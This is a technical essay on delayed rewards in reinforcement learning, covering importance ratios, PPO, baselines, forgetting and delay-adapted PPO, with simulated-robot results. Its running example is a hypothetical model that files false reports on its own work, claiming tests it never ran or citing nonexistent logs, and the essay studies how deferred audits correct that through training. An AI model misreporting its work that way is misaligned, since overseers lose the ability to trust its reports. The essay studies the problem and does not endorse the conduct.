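# Delayed rewards in gradient training: policy staleness rather than discounting

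## Two ways a delay can matter: a fine that comes late and an update that comes late

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the training program adjusts the model so that actions with good scores become more likely and actions with bad scores less likely. The score can arrive within seconds for a game or a math problem, but may take months for a forecast or a piece of research. This delay mostly does not weaken the score's effect on training, because of what goes into an update. People are different in this respect, since a distant punishment does seem to lose some of its force for them.

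Suppose a model files reports on its own work, such as which tests it ran and which records it checked. When a report is filed, nobody can tell whether it is true. A year later, auditors draw one report in twenty at random, compare it with the logs, and attach a penalty if it is false. This kind of check is a deferred audit. If the model decides what to report by weighing gains against expected penalties, as an employee might, the penalty is a year away when it decides. If the penalty works only through training, the model need not anticipate it. The penalty is then a number by which a program multiplies an adjustment to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior.

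### What a year does to a fine

Economists usually describe impatience with exponential discounting. A fine $F$ due in $D$ weeks counts today as

$$V = \delta^{D} F,$$

where $\delta$ is a number below 1. If a fine loses 5% of its remaining weight with each week of waiting, $\delta$ is 0.95, and a fine of 1 due in 52 weeks counts as $0.95^{52}$, or about 0.07. Suppose a false report is worth 1 to the filer and the fine is 30. With an audit chance of one in twenty, an immediate audit carries an expected cost of 1.5, and lying does not pay. Put the audit a year off and the expected cost falls to about 0.10. To restore the old deterrent the auditors would have to raise the fine more than fourteenfold, to about 430. (Five percent a week is a severe rate. At 5% a year the late fine would keep 95% of its weight.)

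Hyperbolic discounting, which often fits observed human and animal choices better, replaces the power with a fraction:

$$V = \frac{F}{1 + kD}.$$

With $k$ at about 0.053, the first week of delay again reduces the fine's weight by 5%, but later weeks reduce it by less. The fifty-second week takes off only about 1.4%, and the fine a year away still counts as 0.27. A hyperbolic discounter also changes its mind as the date approaches. An audit that looked negligible in January can look serious in December, long after the report was filed.

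Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, add the exponential factor to Gary Becker's standard 1968 economic model of crime, in which an offender compares the expected utility of offending with that of staying honest. The factor shrinks the punishment term, so a longer wait makes offending more attractive. Their data from 41 police areas in England and Wales between 1994 and 2008 only partly support this prediction. The time from offense to verdict had a significant effect on theft but none on burglary or violence.

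Other research on deterrence also gives little support to simple discounting. In his review *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, and that the effect of swiftness is ambiguous even in theory. A person is always better off paying a fine later, but may rationally prefer to get a prison term over with. The usual evidence for swiftness is HOPE, a Hawaiian probation program that punished violations almost immediately with a few days in jail. But HOPE also changed the certainty and severity of punishment, as Dušek and Traxler (2024) point out in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, and later trials did not reproduce its results. Older psychological experiments do isolate timing, but they typically used delays of seconds.

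A tax experiment comes closest to the audited reports. In *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments*, Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues (2012) had 52 students earn 20 euros, asked them to pay 30% of it in tax, and told them that a die roll would decide, with a one in six chance, whether anyone checked. The die was rolled immediately for some students and three weeks later for the others. Only 28% of the first group paid in full, against 59% of the second. The researchers attribute the difference to dread, because paying honestly spares the taxpayer three weeks of worry. The sample is small, but *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions* (Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler, 2016) found an effect in the same direction with 126 students over 22 rounds. Compliance averaged 69% when students learned about audits only at the end of the session and 51% when they learned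 every round. The gap opened gradually as the students with immediate feedback paid less and less, which suggests that experience of rarely being audited mattered as well as dread.

In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021) had people play a card game in which they could cheat, and separately varied when players learned they had been caught and when they were punished. Players took 38% of their chances to cheat when both came promptly, and 53% when the news was immediate but the punishment was late, as discounting would predict. When both were late, the figure fell back to 38%, which discounting cannot explain. The delays were only a few rounds within a 45-minute session, so the results don't give a rate that could be applied to a delay of a year.

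In all three experiments, the delay affects people who know about it in advance. Dušek and Traxler instead studied what people do after the punishment reaches them. Speed cameras in a Czech town produced a backlog in which some tickets went out up to three months late, and the researchers later arranged for the office to process other tickets in random order. Drivers who received a ticket became 34 to 44% less likely to speed, and the drop was about as large for late tickets as for prompt ones. (Lateness did reduce the share of fines paid on time, by 7 to 9%, perhaps because drivers thought a slow office would not pursue unpaid fines.) Scholars surveyed by the researchers had expected delay to weaken the effect on driving, but it only postponed it. These late tickets are a better guide to a late update than the discounted fine is, although the comparison is limited because drivers revise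 beliefs and a training program revises weights.

### What goes into an update

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. A trajectory is one recorded run of the policy, from the prompt to the end of the report. The reward is the number the scorer gives the trajectory. In the audit, for example, it might be −1 for a false report and 0 for a true one.

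The same score can be good on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so training programs subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward in that situation. The difference is called the advantage. If one audited report in ten is false, the average reward is −0.1, so a false report has an advantage of −0.9 and a true one has an advantage of +0.1. Subtracting such a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction.

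Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the policy-gradient update in a form that covers most current methods. With the advantage $A$ as the score, it is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Moving the weights along the gradient on the right makes the recorded action more likely. The size of the advantage sets how far to move them, and its sign sets whether to move along the gradient or against it. The program does this for every token of the report and adds up the results. With the numbers above, the multiplier that makes the tokens of a false report less likely is nine times as large as the one that makes the tokens of a true report more likely. The program computes all this from the text, the advantage and the current weights, without using the date.

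Strictly, the formula assumes that the policy receiving the update also produced the trajectory. After a year that may well be false, and so it helps to have two names: the behavior policy is the version that produced the trajectory, and the current policy is the version that receives the update. The importance ratio compares them on the recorded action:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s)},$$

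the current policy's probability of the action divided by the behavior policy's. Suppose the model gave a certain token in a false report a probability of 0.4 when it wrote the report and gives it 0.1 now. The ratio is 0.25, and a program that weights by the ratio counts that token a quarter as much, because the current policy would produce it a quarter as often in the same place. If the policy has not changed, the ratio is 1 and the weighting does nothing. Any change to an update that allows for data from another policy, this weighting included, is an off-policy correction.

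Two algorithms that use the ratio recur throughout the literature on late and stale data. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a variant of which was used to train the early ChatGPT. PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio, does the same with the ratio clipped to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2, and keeps the lower result. Once the ratio has left that range in the direction the advantage favors, PPO stops pushing the action's probability further that way, but it still corrects a probability that has moved the wrong way.

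DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the extra network that PPO uses to estimate the baseline. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four reports on one job are true and the fourth is false, each true report gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the false one gets about −1.73.

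### Hours, steps and updates

"Delay" can mean wall-clock time, the number of steps within a trajectory, or the number of policy updates. Much of the confusion about late rewards comes from switching between these meanings without saying so.

In what follows, delay means wall-clock time: the year between the report and the update computed from it.

Steps are where reinforcement learning has a discount of its own. The return from step $t$, the quantity that training tries to raise, is

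$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. It looks just like the economists' $\delta$, but the exponent counts steps. Take a report of 400 tokens with the audit's verdict entered as a reward on the last one. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the share of the penalty that reaches the first token is $0.99^{399}$, about 0.02, and it is 0.02 whether the auditors took a second or a year. In training language models from human feedback even this discount is normally absent. Lambert reports that virtually all implementations set $\gamma$ to 1, because the reward judges the whole answer and there is no good reason to count its early tokens for less. He expects that discounting may return for agents that take many separate actions, such as calling tools and browsing.

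Discounting can shrink the audit's penalty if someone records the year as steps. If an agent's trajectory runs for 365 daily steps, with the false report on the first day and the audit on the last, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 would cut the penalty to about 3% of its full size. That cut would come from the designer's choice of $\gamma$ and of what counts as one trajectory. A designer who wanted the full penalty could set $\gamma$ to 1 or score the report as a trajectory by itself.

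Policy lag is the number of updates between the behavior policy and the current policy, not the time elapsed. A model that sits unchanged on a server for a year has a lag of zero, while a model in the middle of a training run can accumulate a lag of several updates in minutes. Ordinary training already tolerates a little lag. According to Lambert, programs commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of data before refreshing the policy that the ratio uses for comparison. In asynchronous systems, some processors generate text while others compute updates, and the generating processors use old weights until the next synchronization.

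Policy staleness is how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from those of the behavior policy. This distance is what changes the calculation, and the lag is only a proxy for it. A hundred tiny updates may move the model's probabilities less than one large update, or may move them on other kinds of text but not on the reports.

The claim under test is that a delay changes the update from a recorded trajectory only through other updates made in the meantime. Suppose the trajectory's reward and baseline are fixed, and the policy's weights and the training program's state, including its learning rate and running averages of past gradients, are the same as when the trajectory was recorded. The update then has the same size and direction after a year as after a second. If the policy has changed since the recording, the update may be weaker, stronger or misdirected, and the difference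 depends on the policy's staleness.

This claim concerns only the strength of an update, and delay can still do harm. The model may go on filing false reports throughout that year, much as the Czech drivers went on speeding until their tickets came. The claim also does not cover a model that plans around its later training, for which an expected update could work much as an expected fine does. Two kinds of result would count against the claim: a weaker update from older data even though the policy had not changed, or a loss of strength that grew with elapsed time while staleness stayed fixed.

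## One false report penalized a year later: the arithmetic of the update

If gradient updates discounted elapsed time, the discount would have to appear somewhere in the formula behind them. Training tries to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ produces it. To get that probability, start with the chance of the prompt, $d_0(s_0)$, and multiply at every step by the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for what follows:

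$$p_\theta(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The derivation, which Lambert sets out in full, uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ to turn the gradient of $J$ back into an average over trajectories. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the prompt and the environment vanish because they do not depend on the weights. What remains is

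$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The index $t$ counts actions, and no other symbol refers to time. One could model the auditors' year as a single slow transition in the environment from "filed" to "checked", but that transition would be part of $P$, which has dropped out. The year can therefore affect the update only by changing the reward or the weights.

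For reports that came from an older behavior policy, importance sampling averages over the old trajectories and gives each one a weight:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give this form for language models. The prompt and environment factors cancel in the fraction, leaving the product of the report's per-token importance ratios. Over a long text this product can become very large or very small, so many programs weight each token by its own ratio instead. If the policy has not changed, every ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to the original.

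In practice the ratios may differ slightly from 1 even then. Han and Hu point out that training systems typically generate text with one engine and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. But this mismatch already exists a second after the report, and waiting a year does not increase it.

### A policy with two actions

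Suppose the model can file only two reports, a false one and a true one. It has a number called a logit for each, $z_F$ and $z_T$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of a false report is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_F}}{e^{z_F} + e^{z_T}}.$$

A false report earns −1 and a true one earns 0. For the moment there is no baseline, so the advantage is simply the reward. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z_F$ is $1-p$, and one penalized false report therefore moves its logit by

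$$\Delta z_F = -\eta\,(1-p),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The other logit rises by the same amount. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the rule for any number of actions. The less likely the penalized action, the larger the step: 0.9 of the learning rate for an action with probability 0.1, but only 0.1 for an action with probability 0.9.

At $p = 0.5$ the step is −0.5 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, the false report's logit falls by 0.05, the true report's rises by 0.05, and the probability of a false report drops from 0.5 to 0.475. The result is the same whether the program calculates the update a minute or a year after the report, provided the policy is still at 0.5. If the step shrank by 5% a week, as the fine did for the impatient filer, it would be about −0.035 times the learning rate after a year instead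 of −0.5.

Other training may change the policy during the year. For example, rewards for finished jobs might teach the model to claim tests it never ran, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 by the time the verdicts come in. The stored reports date from $p = 0.5$, so half of them are false. Each false one moves the logit by 0.1 (in units of the learning rate), so the average is 0.05 per stored report. Weighting each false report by its importance ratio, 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, raises the average to 0.09.

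If $p$ has instead fallen to 0.1, each stored false report moves the logit by 0.9, and the uncorrected average is 0.45. The ratio is now 0.2, so the corrected average is again 0.09.

| Probability of a false report at the update | Stale penalty, uncorrected | Stale penalty, corrected | Fresh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unchanged) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (behavior has spread) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
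| 0.1 (behavior has faded) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The table gives the average downward step per report, in units of the learning rate. The last column covers reports that come from the current policy and that the program penalizes immediately. In that case, a false report occurs with probability $p$ and lowers the logit by $1-p$, so the average step is $p(1-p)$. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives a consistent formula for the expected gradient, in which the reward multiplies the same two factors.

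Without correction, the stale penalty is too weak by almost half if the behavior has spread, and five times too strong if it has faded. Correction makes it match the fresh penalty in both cases.

The corrected step of 0.09 is still well below the 0.25 that the same reports would have produced on the day the model filed them. This difference comes from the change in the policy rather than the delay, since a report filed and penalized within one second under the current policy also gives 0.09. At $p = 0.9$ nearly every report earns −1, and at $p = 0.1$ nearly every report earns 0, so rewards vary little between reports. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the reward's standard deviation under the current policy is small, even if the average reward is far from the best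 possible. In the two-action case, that standard deviation is 0.5 at the start and 0.3 after either drift, and the average step is its square.

Once false reporting has become the model's habit, a penalty has little effect on it, even if the audit is prompt. Prompt audits help because penalties can arrive while $p$ is still near 0.5.

### What a baseline changes

The uncorrected figures depend on scoring false reports −1 and true ones 0, without subtracting a baseline. Most programs subtract one, as does the otherwise identical update rule in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), a study of problems with a single choice and no later states. If the baseline is the average reward of the stored reports, −0.5, a false report has an advantage of −0.5 and a true one has +0.5, so the true reports also push down the false report's logit.

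The baseline changes the uncorrected averages but not the corrected ones, where its contributions cancel. At $p = 0.9$ the false reports contribute 0.025 to the uncorrected average and the true ones 0.225, and at $p = 0.1$ the two numbers are swapped. The total is 0.25 in both cases, the same as on the day of filing. With this baseline, an uncorrected update therefore does not weaken as the policy drifts, and it ends up almost three times as strong as a fresh one whether $p$ has risen to 0.9 or fallen to 0.1. A stale penalty is too weak against a spreading behavior when the penalty is used alone, but not with every advantage computed from it.

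Han and Hu show that a baseline is neutral only if the program uses the full ratio. Programs often cap the ratio to keep updates stable. If the cap is 1 and $p$ is 0.9, the average step is 0.05 without the baseline and 0.07 with it, while the correct value is 0.09. Two programs with the same data and the same cap would therefore learn at different speeds if only one subtracted a constant from every reward.

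### Waiting steps, missing behavior and rare audits

Discounting also shrinks the penalty if an agent keeps checking whether the auditors have answered and the program stores each check as an action, just as it does when the year is recorded as 365 daily steps. After 500 checks with a discount factor of 0.99, only $0.99^{500}$ of the penalty, or about 0.007, is credited to the report, and the update at $p = 0.5$ shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.003.

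With the discount factor at 1, the extra steps add nothing to the gradient if waiting was the only possible action at each check, because an action with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0 and cannot become more likely. The penalty can still shrink a second way, because PPO programs often compute advantages with Generalized Advantage Estimation, which has its own factor per step. Lambert's sample code sets this factor to 0.95 even though the discount factor is 1. If the network that estimates future rewards cannot predict the verdict, the penalty enters only at the last step, and the report's advantage includes only $0.95^{500}$ of it, which is practically nothing. Scoring the report as a trajectory by itself avoids both problems.

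Correction also has a limit that no discount factor can remove. Han and Hu state that correction requires the behavior policy to give positive probability to every response the current policy could produce. Suppose the model learned during the year to cite log files that do not exist, which the old version never did. None of the stored reports contains such a citation, so there is no sample to reweight, and the old audits cannot directly penalize the new kind of falsehood.

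A very small probability satisfies the condition but makes individual updates unreliable. If the old policy invented a log file once in a thousand reports and the current one does so nine times in ten, the ratio is 900. The average over many batches is still correct, but more than a third of batches of a thousand reports would contain no such case, and in the rest a few reports would outweigh all the others. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes the same problem for single tokens, where a few that were unlikely under the behavior policy can dominate the gradient.

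Rare audits shrink the average update. An unaudited report produces no update, so if auditors check one report in twenty, the average step per filed report is a twentieth of the figure in the table, or 0.0125 instead of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Delaying the audits from one year to four would not change that average as long as the policy stayed the same. A designer can make up for the rare audits by multiplying the penalty by twenty, which restores the average but makes the updates noisier because they rest on fewer reports.

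Only the audit rate counts in the update, unlike in the employee's expected fine. If the model files 1,000 reports a month and auditors check 50 of them, a year's delay makes each penalty arrive a year later but doesn't remove any.

### Whether later training wears an update away

The figures so far give the size of an update when the program applies it. Training usually continues afterwards and may undo part of the change. If it does so steadily, delaying a penalty by a year, until just before the model goes into service, would increase its effect on the deployed model, because less training would follow it.

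Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use a formula for this erosion. They ask how the final model would differ if the program had left out one example at one particular step. To a first approximation, each later update $k$ multiplies the example's original effect on the weights by

$$I - \eta_k H_k,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the later batch curves around the current weights. Along a single direction with curvature $h$, the factor is just $1 - \eta h$. If that comes to 0.99, then 500 later updates leave 0.007 of the original effect, the same fraction as the discount over 500 steps. Here, though, the exponent counts later updates, and the factor depends on their content. In a direction where the later loss is flat, the factor is 1 and nothing fades.

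According to their analysis, later examples reduce an early example's influence mainly when they resemble it. A text about quantum computing has less effect on the final model if many others on the subject follow, because the model would have learned the same thing from them. An early penalty for false reports would likewise have less effect if a hundred similar penalties followed, but the model would still retain the lesson.

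In the two-action policy, the effect can also run the other way. Suppose two copies of the policy differ by one early penalty and then follow the same average update rule, with a learning rate of 0.1. If false reports are already rare ($p = 0.1$), each update shrinks the difference between the copies' logits by about 1.4%, because the copy without the early penalty takes larger steps. At $p = 0.9$, each update widens the difference by 1.4%, because the early penalty has moved its copy closer to $p = 0.5$, where steps are larger.

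Wang, Song and colleagues measured how much examples from different points in training influenced the final version of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. Examples from a very short stretch at the start had a large influence, those from the long middle had little, and influence rose again toward the end, so more recent examples were not always more influential.

Weight decay also erodes past updates, but more uniformly. AdamW, the dominant optimizer for pretraining language models, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) builds on the observation that this makes the final weights a moving average of past updates. The average reaches back about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a learning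 rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. With the same decay and a learning rate of 0.000001, typical of the small rates used in fine-tuning, it is 10 million steps, and the decay hardly matters.

Even in pretraining, models do not always retain the last data best. Bergsma and colleagues trained sets of ten models with 610 million parameters, placing a block of computer code in a different tenth of the run for each model. In one set, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the run, and the models did best on code when the block came before the drop. A late penalty is weakened in the same way if it arrives when the learning rate is close to zero. The schedule causes this weakening, and a designer can avoid it by raising the learning rate again.

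These results concern text prediction, but other experiments that follow skills or facts through later training can show severe losses. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model in four stages, on mathematics, search, e-commerce tasks and then instruction following. The score on a search test was 45.2 after the search stage and 14.6 after the e-commerce stage. It then recovered to 33.5 during the last stage, which was meant to teach instruction following, not search. Mathematics fell from 25.8 to 6.0 over two stages and came back to 10.2. A discount could lower these scores, but it could not make them rise again.

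The kind of later training can matter more than the amount. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts one after another. After twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones when every fact had been taught as a repeated statement, and 46% when every fact had been taught through 24 varied examples. They also separately varied the format of one original fact and of the ten that followed it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the original by about 38 percentage points, while the original's own format had no clear effect.

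O'Neill and colleagues also found that an update can outlast the behavior it produced. In 54 cases where a fact was taught by repetition, the model failed every question at the end. In the median such case, it kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a plain statement of the fact. By analogy, a model that goes back to filing false reports may retain some of the change from an old penalty.

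The fact experiments probably overstate how quickly a penalty would fade, because they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text, and distillation, which trains it to match another model's probabilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *RL's Razor* (2025) both report that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, results from both methods fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Forgetting therefore seems to track the same kind of distance as policy staleness. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained on several environments in sequence consistently resisted forgetting, and that training on five in a row worked about as well as training on all five together.

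The order of training can leave a trace in a model without determining which update prevails. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn and found that a single direction in its activations encoded how recently each had appeared. The trace was still there after thirty more passes over all six datasets mixed together.

Early training can also limit what later training achieves. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on chat and mathematics, in both orders. Training on the second subject usually reduced performance on the first, most of all when mathematics followed chat, but training on the first also limited performance on the second. A model that began with mathematics ended 9.6 points below a chat-only model on chat, whereas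 one that began with chat ended only 1.3 points below a mathematics-only model on mathematics. Cai and colleagues attribute the larger gap to mathematics training concentrating the policy's probabilities on fewer answers. The two-action policy is similarly concentrated at $p = 0.9$, where a new penalty moves it very little.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a more damaging version in game and robot agents. It found that excessive training on an agent's first interactions could ruin the rest of its learning, even when the data it collected later were good enough to learn from, and attributed this to overfitting to early experience. A later survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that researchers now favor more measurable causes, such as units that no longer respond to any input and weights that have grown too large. In a network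 with that kind of damage, a late penalty could have little effect even after a full correction for policy staleness, because the training done before the penalty arrived has left the network less able to change.

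## Simulated robots whose rewards arrive late: measuring the cost of waiting

Even if a late penalty keeps its full strength, the model continues to act before the penalty arrives. *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov, 2023) proves a limit on how much this reduces performance over a whole run, and tests a correction for late data on simulated robots.

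In their setting, a learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ possible actions. Every action has a cost, and the learner finds out only the costs of the actions it took. The costs of episode $k$ arrive $d_k$ episodes later. An adversary fixes all the costs and delays before the run starts, and may change the costs arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The learner's regret is its total expected cost minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

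$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} V^{\pi_k}(c_k) - \min_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V^{\pi}(c_k).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, $c_k$ stands for that episode's costs, and $V^{\pi}(c)$ is the expected cost of one episode under policy $\pi$.

To apply this to the audited reports, we can treat each report as a one-step episode, with a loss of 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. The best fixed policy files only true reports, so the regret is the expected number of false ones. Suppose the model files 1,000 reports a day, half of them false, and each verdict takes 30 days. By the time the first verdict arrives, the model has filed 15,000 false reports. A larger penalty would not reduce that number, because no penalty reaches the model during those 30 days. If auditors checked one report in twenty but gave their verdicts immediately, the first penalty would come after about 40 reports.

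These delays are measured in episodes, so a longer wait matters only if more episodes happen during it. If the model filed nothing while the auditors worked, a year's wait would not add to the regret.

### What the delay term pays for

For a learner that does not know in advance how the environment responds to its actions, Lancewicki and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$R_K = \tilde O\left(H^3 S\sqrt{AK} + H^3\sqrt{D}\right),$$

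where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. The $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, and the formula also leaves out smaller terms, including one that grows with the longest delay. The first term is the price of learning without any delay. The second contains neither $S$ nor $A$, so a delay need not cost more in an environment with many states than in one with few. Some such term is unavoidable. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, had already shown that no algorithm can guarantee a delay term smaller than the order of $H\sqrt{D}$.

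If every verdict takes 30 days, each report's verdict arrives 30,000 reports later. $\sqrt{D}$ is about 55,000 after 100 days and about 110,000 after 400 days. Because the constants are hidden, only the ratio between these values is meaningful. The delay term doubles while the number of reports quadruples, so the delay term per report halves.

The square root comes from a trade-off in the learning rate $\eta$. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour compare the real learner with an imaginary one that has every episode's costs without delay, even those of the episode it is about to play. In the simplest case, where the learner eventually sees the costs of all actions, the imaginary learner's regret at each step of the episode is at most $\log A/\eta$, since a higher rate lets it move to good actions sooner. The real learner lags behind by the updates it has not yet received, each of which would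 have moved its policy by an amount proportional to $\eta$. Episode $k$ is missing from the calculation $d_k + 1$ times, which makes $K + D$ missing updates in all. The regret is therefore at most

$$\frac{\log A}{\eta} + \eta H^2 (K + D).$$

The best learning rate makes the two parts equal, and their sum is then $2H\sqrt{(K+D)\log A}$.

A designer who expects long delays should therefore lower the learning rate. If feedback on every episode comes 30 episodes late, $K + D$ is $31K$, and the best rate is the best rate without delay divided by $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6. The lower rate weakens all updates in the run equally, so the algorithm gives each episode's estimated costs the same weight whether they arrive immediately or late.

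The 2023 analysis splits the regret into different parts, and one of them isolates the policy's movement during the wait. For a single state, and without a bonus that encourages exploration, it is

$$\sum_k \sum_a \big(\pi_k(a) - \pi_{k+d_k}(a)\big)\, Q_k(a),$$

where $Q_k(a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ and then following the policy to the end of the episode. The bracket compares the policy that played the episode with the one in place when its feedback arrives. This part, called drift, is zero if the policy has not moved, however long the delay. If the policy has moved, the number of updates in the meantime and the learning rate together limit how large the drift can be.

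### The delay-adapted ratio

The learner estimates an action's cost by dividing the observed cost by the probability with which it chose the action. If an action has probability 0.2 and cost 1, the estimate is 5 when the learner chooses it, on average one episode in five, and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. The learner then lowers the action's logit in proportion to the estimate.

Such estimates are noisy, and a delay can make the noise more harmful. If the action's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 by the time the feedback arrives, a noisy estimate based on the old probability affects an action that the policy now takes three times as often. The proof has to bound this ratio of new to old probability. The ratio stays below a constant in problems with a single choice, but with many steps per episode it can in principle reach $e^{d}$, where $d$ is the longest delay in episodes, or about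 ten trillion for a delay of 30 episodes.

Lancewicki and colleagues therefore multiply each late estimate by a delay-adapted ratio:

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\max\{\pi_{\text{old}}(a),\, \pi_{\text{new}}(a)\}}.$$

If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, $r$ is one third. If it has fallen, $r$ is 1 and the estimate is unchanged. The product of $r$ and the ratio of new to old probability never exceeds 1, so actions that have become more common no longer inflate the variance.

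The drawback is that the estimate is now biased. For the action whose probability rose to 0.6, it is on average only a third of the true loss. Weighted by the new probability, the shortfall is $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$ of that loss, which matches the 0.4 rise in probability. The bias is therefore about the same size as the drift, which the bound has to account for anyway, so the order of the bound doesn't change.

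This bias is a problem for the audit because the ratio weakens the penalties on the behavior that has spread most. If the probability of a false report has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, the late penalty counts for only a third as much. But the ratio depends only on the two probabilities, not on the length of the delay.

The researchers apply the idea to PPO by multiplying its importance ratio by $r$. For the action whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the importance ratio is 3 and $r$ is one third, so their product is 1. They compare this version with one that uses the plain importance ratio and one that ignores the delay, treating the old data as if the current policy had just produced them.

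| Probability of the recorded action, then → now | PPO ignoring the delay | PPO with the plain ratio | Delay-adapted PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 → 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 → 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The table gives the multiplier on the advantage at the start of the update, before any clipping. At that point, delay-adapted PPO in effect caps the importance ratio at 1. Han and Hu describe the side effects of this kind of cap.

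Clipping makes the versions differ further. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a plain ratio of 3, PPO no longer reinforces a good action but penalizes a bad one at triple strength. The delay-adapted version treats both at normal strength. If the probability of a bad action has already fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, both corrected versions don't penalize it further, because the ratio is below 0.8. PPO that ignores the delay penalizes it again as though its probability had not changed.

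### Eight simulated robots

The experiment used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple jointed bodies learn to run, swim or reach for a target. The program collected data in batches of 2,048 steps, stored each batch, and released it to the learner only after a fixed delay. The robots themselves always perceived their current position without delay. (Acting on an outdated view of one's own position is a separate problem, and Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour note that even planning then becomes computationally hard.)

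In the main comparison, rewards arrived 100,000 steps, or 48 batches, late in a run of 5 million steps. PPO went through each batch ten times in groups of 64 steps, making 320 gradient updates per batch, so the policy lag was about 15,000 updates. Each result is an average over five random seeds. The two corrected versions differed only in their objective, and the researchers did not tune either.

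Delay-adapted PPO did better than PPO with the plain ratio in at least four of the eight environments and about equally well in most of the others. The exception was a double-pendulum balancing task, where the results were extremely noisy. PPO that ignored the delay did not converge and swung between high and low reward. In single runs on some tasks, it initially learned as fast as the other two or slightly faster, then collapsed and did not recover, sometimes with only a small delay. Lancewicki and colleagues explain that this version divides by the current policy's probability of an old action, so a single action can cause an enormous update when that probability has dropped almost to zero.

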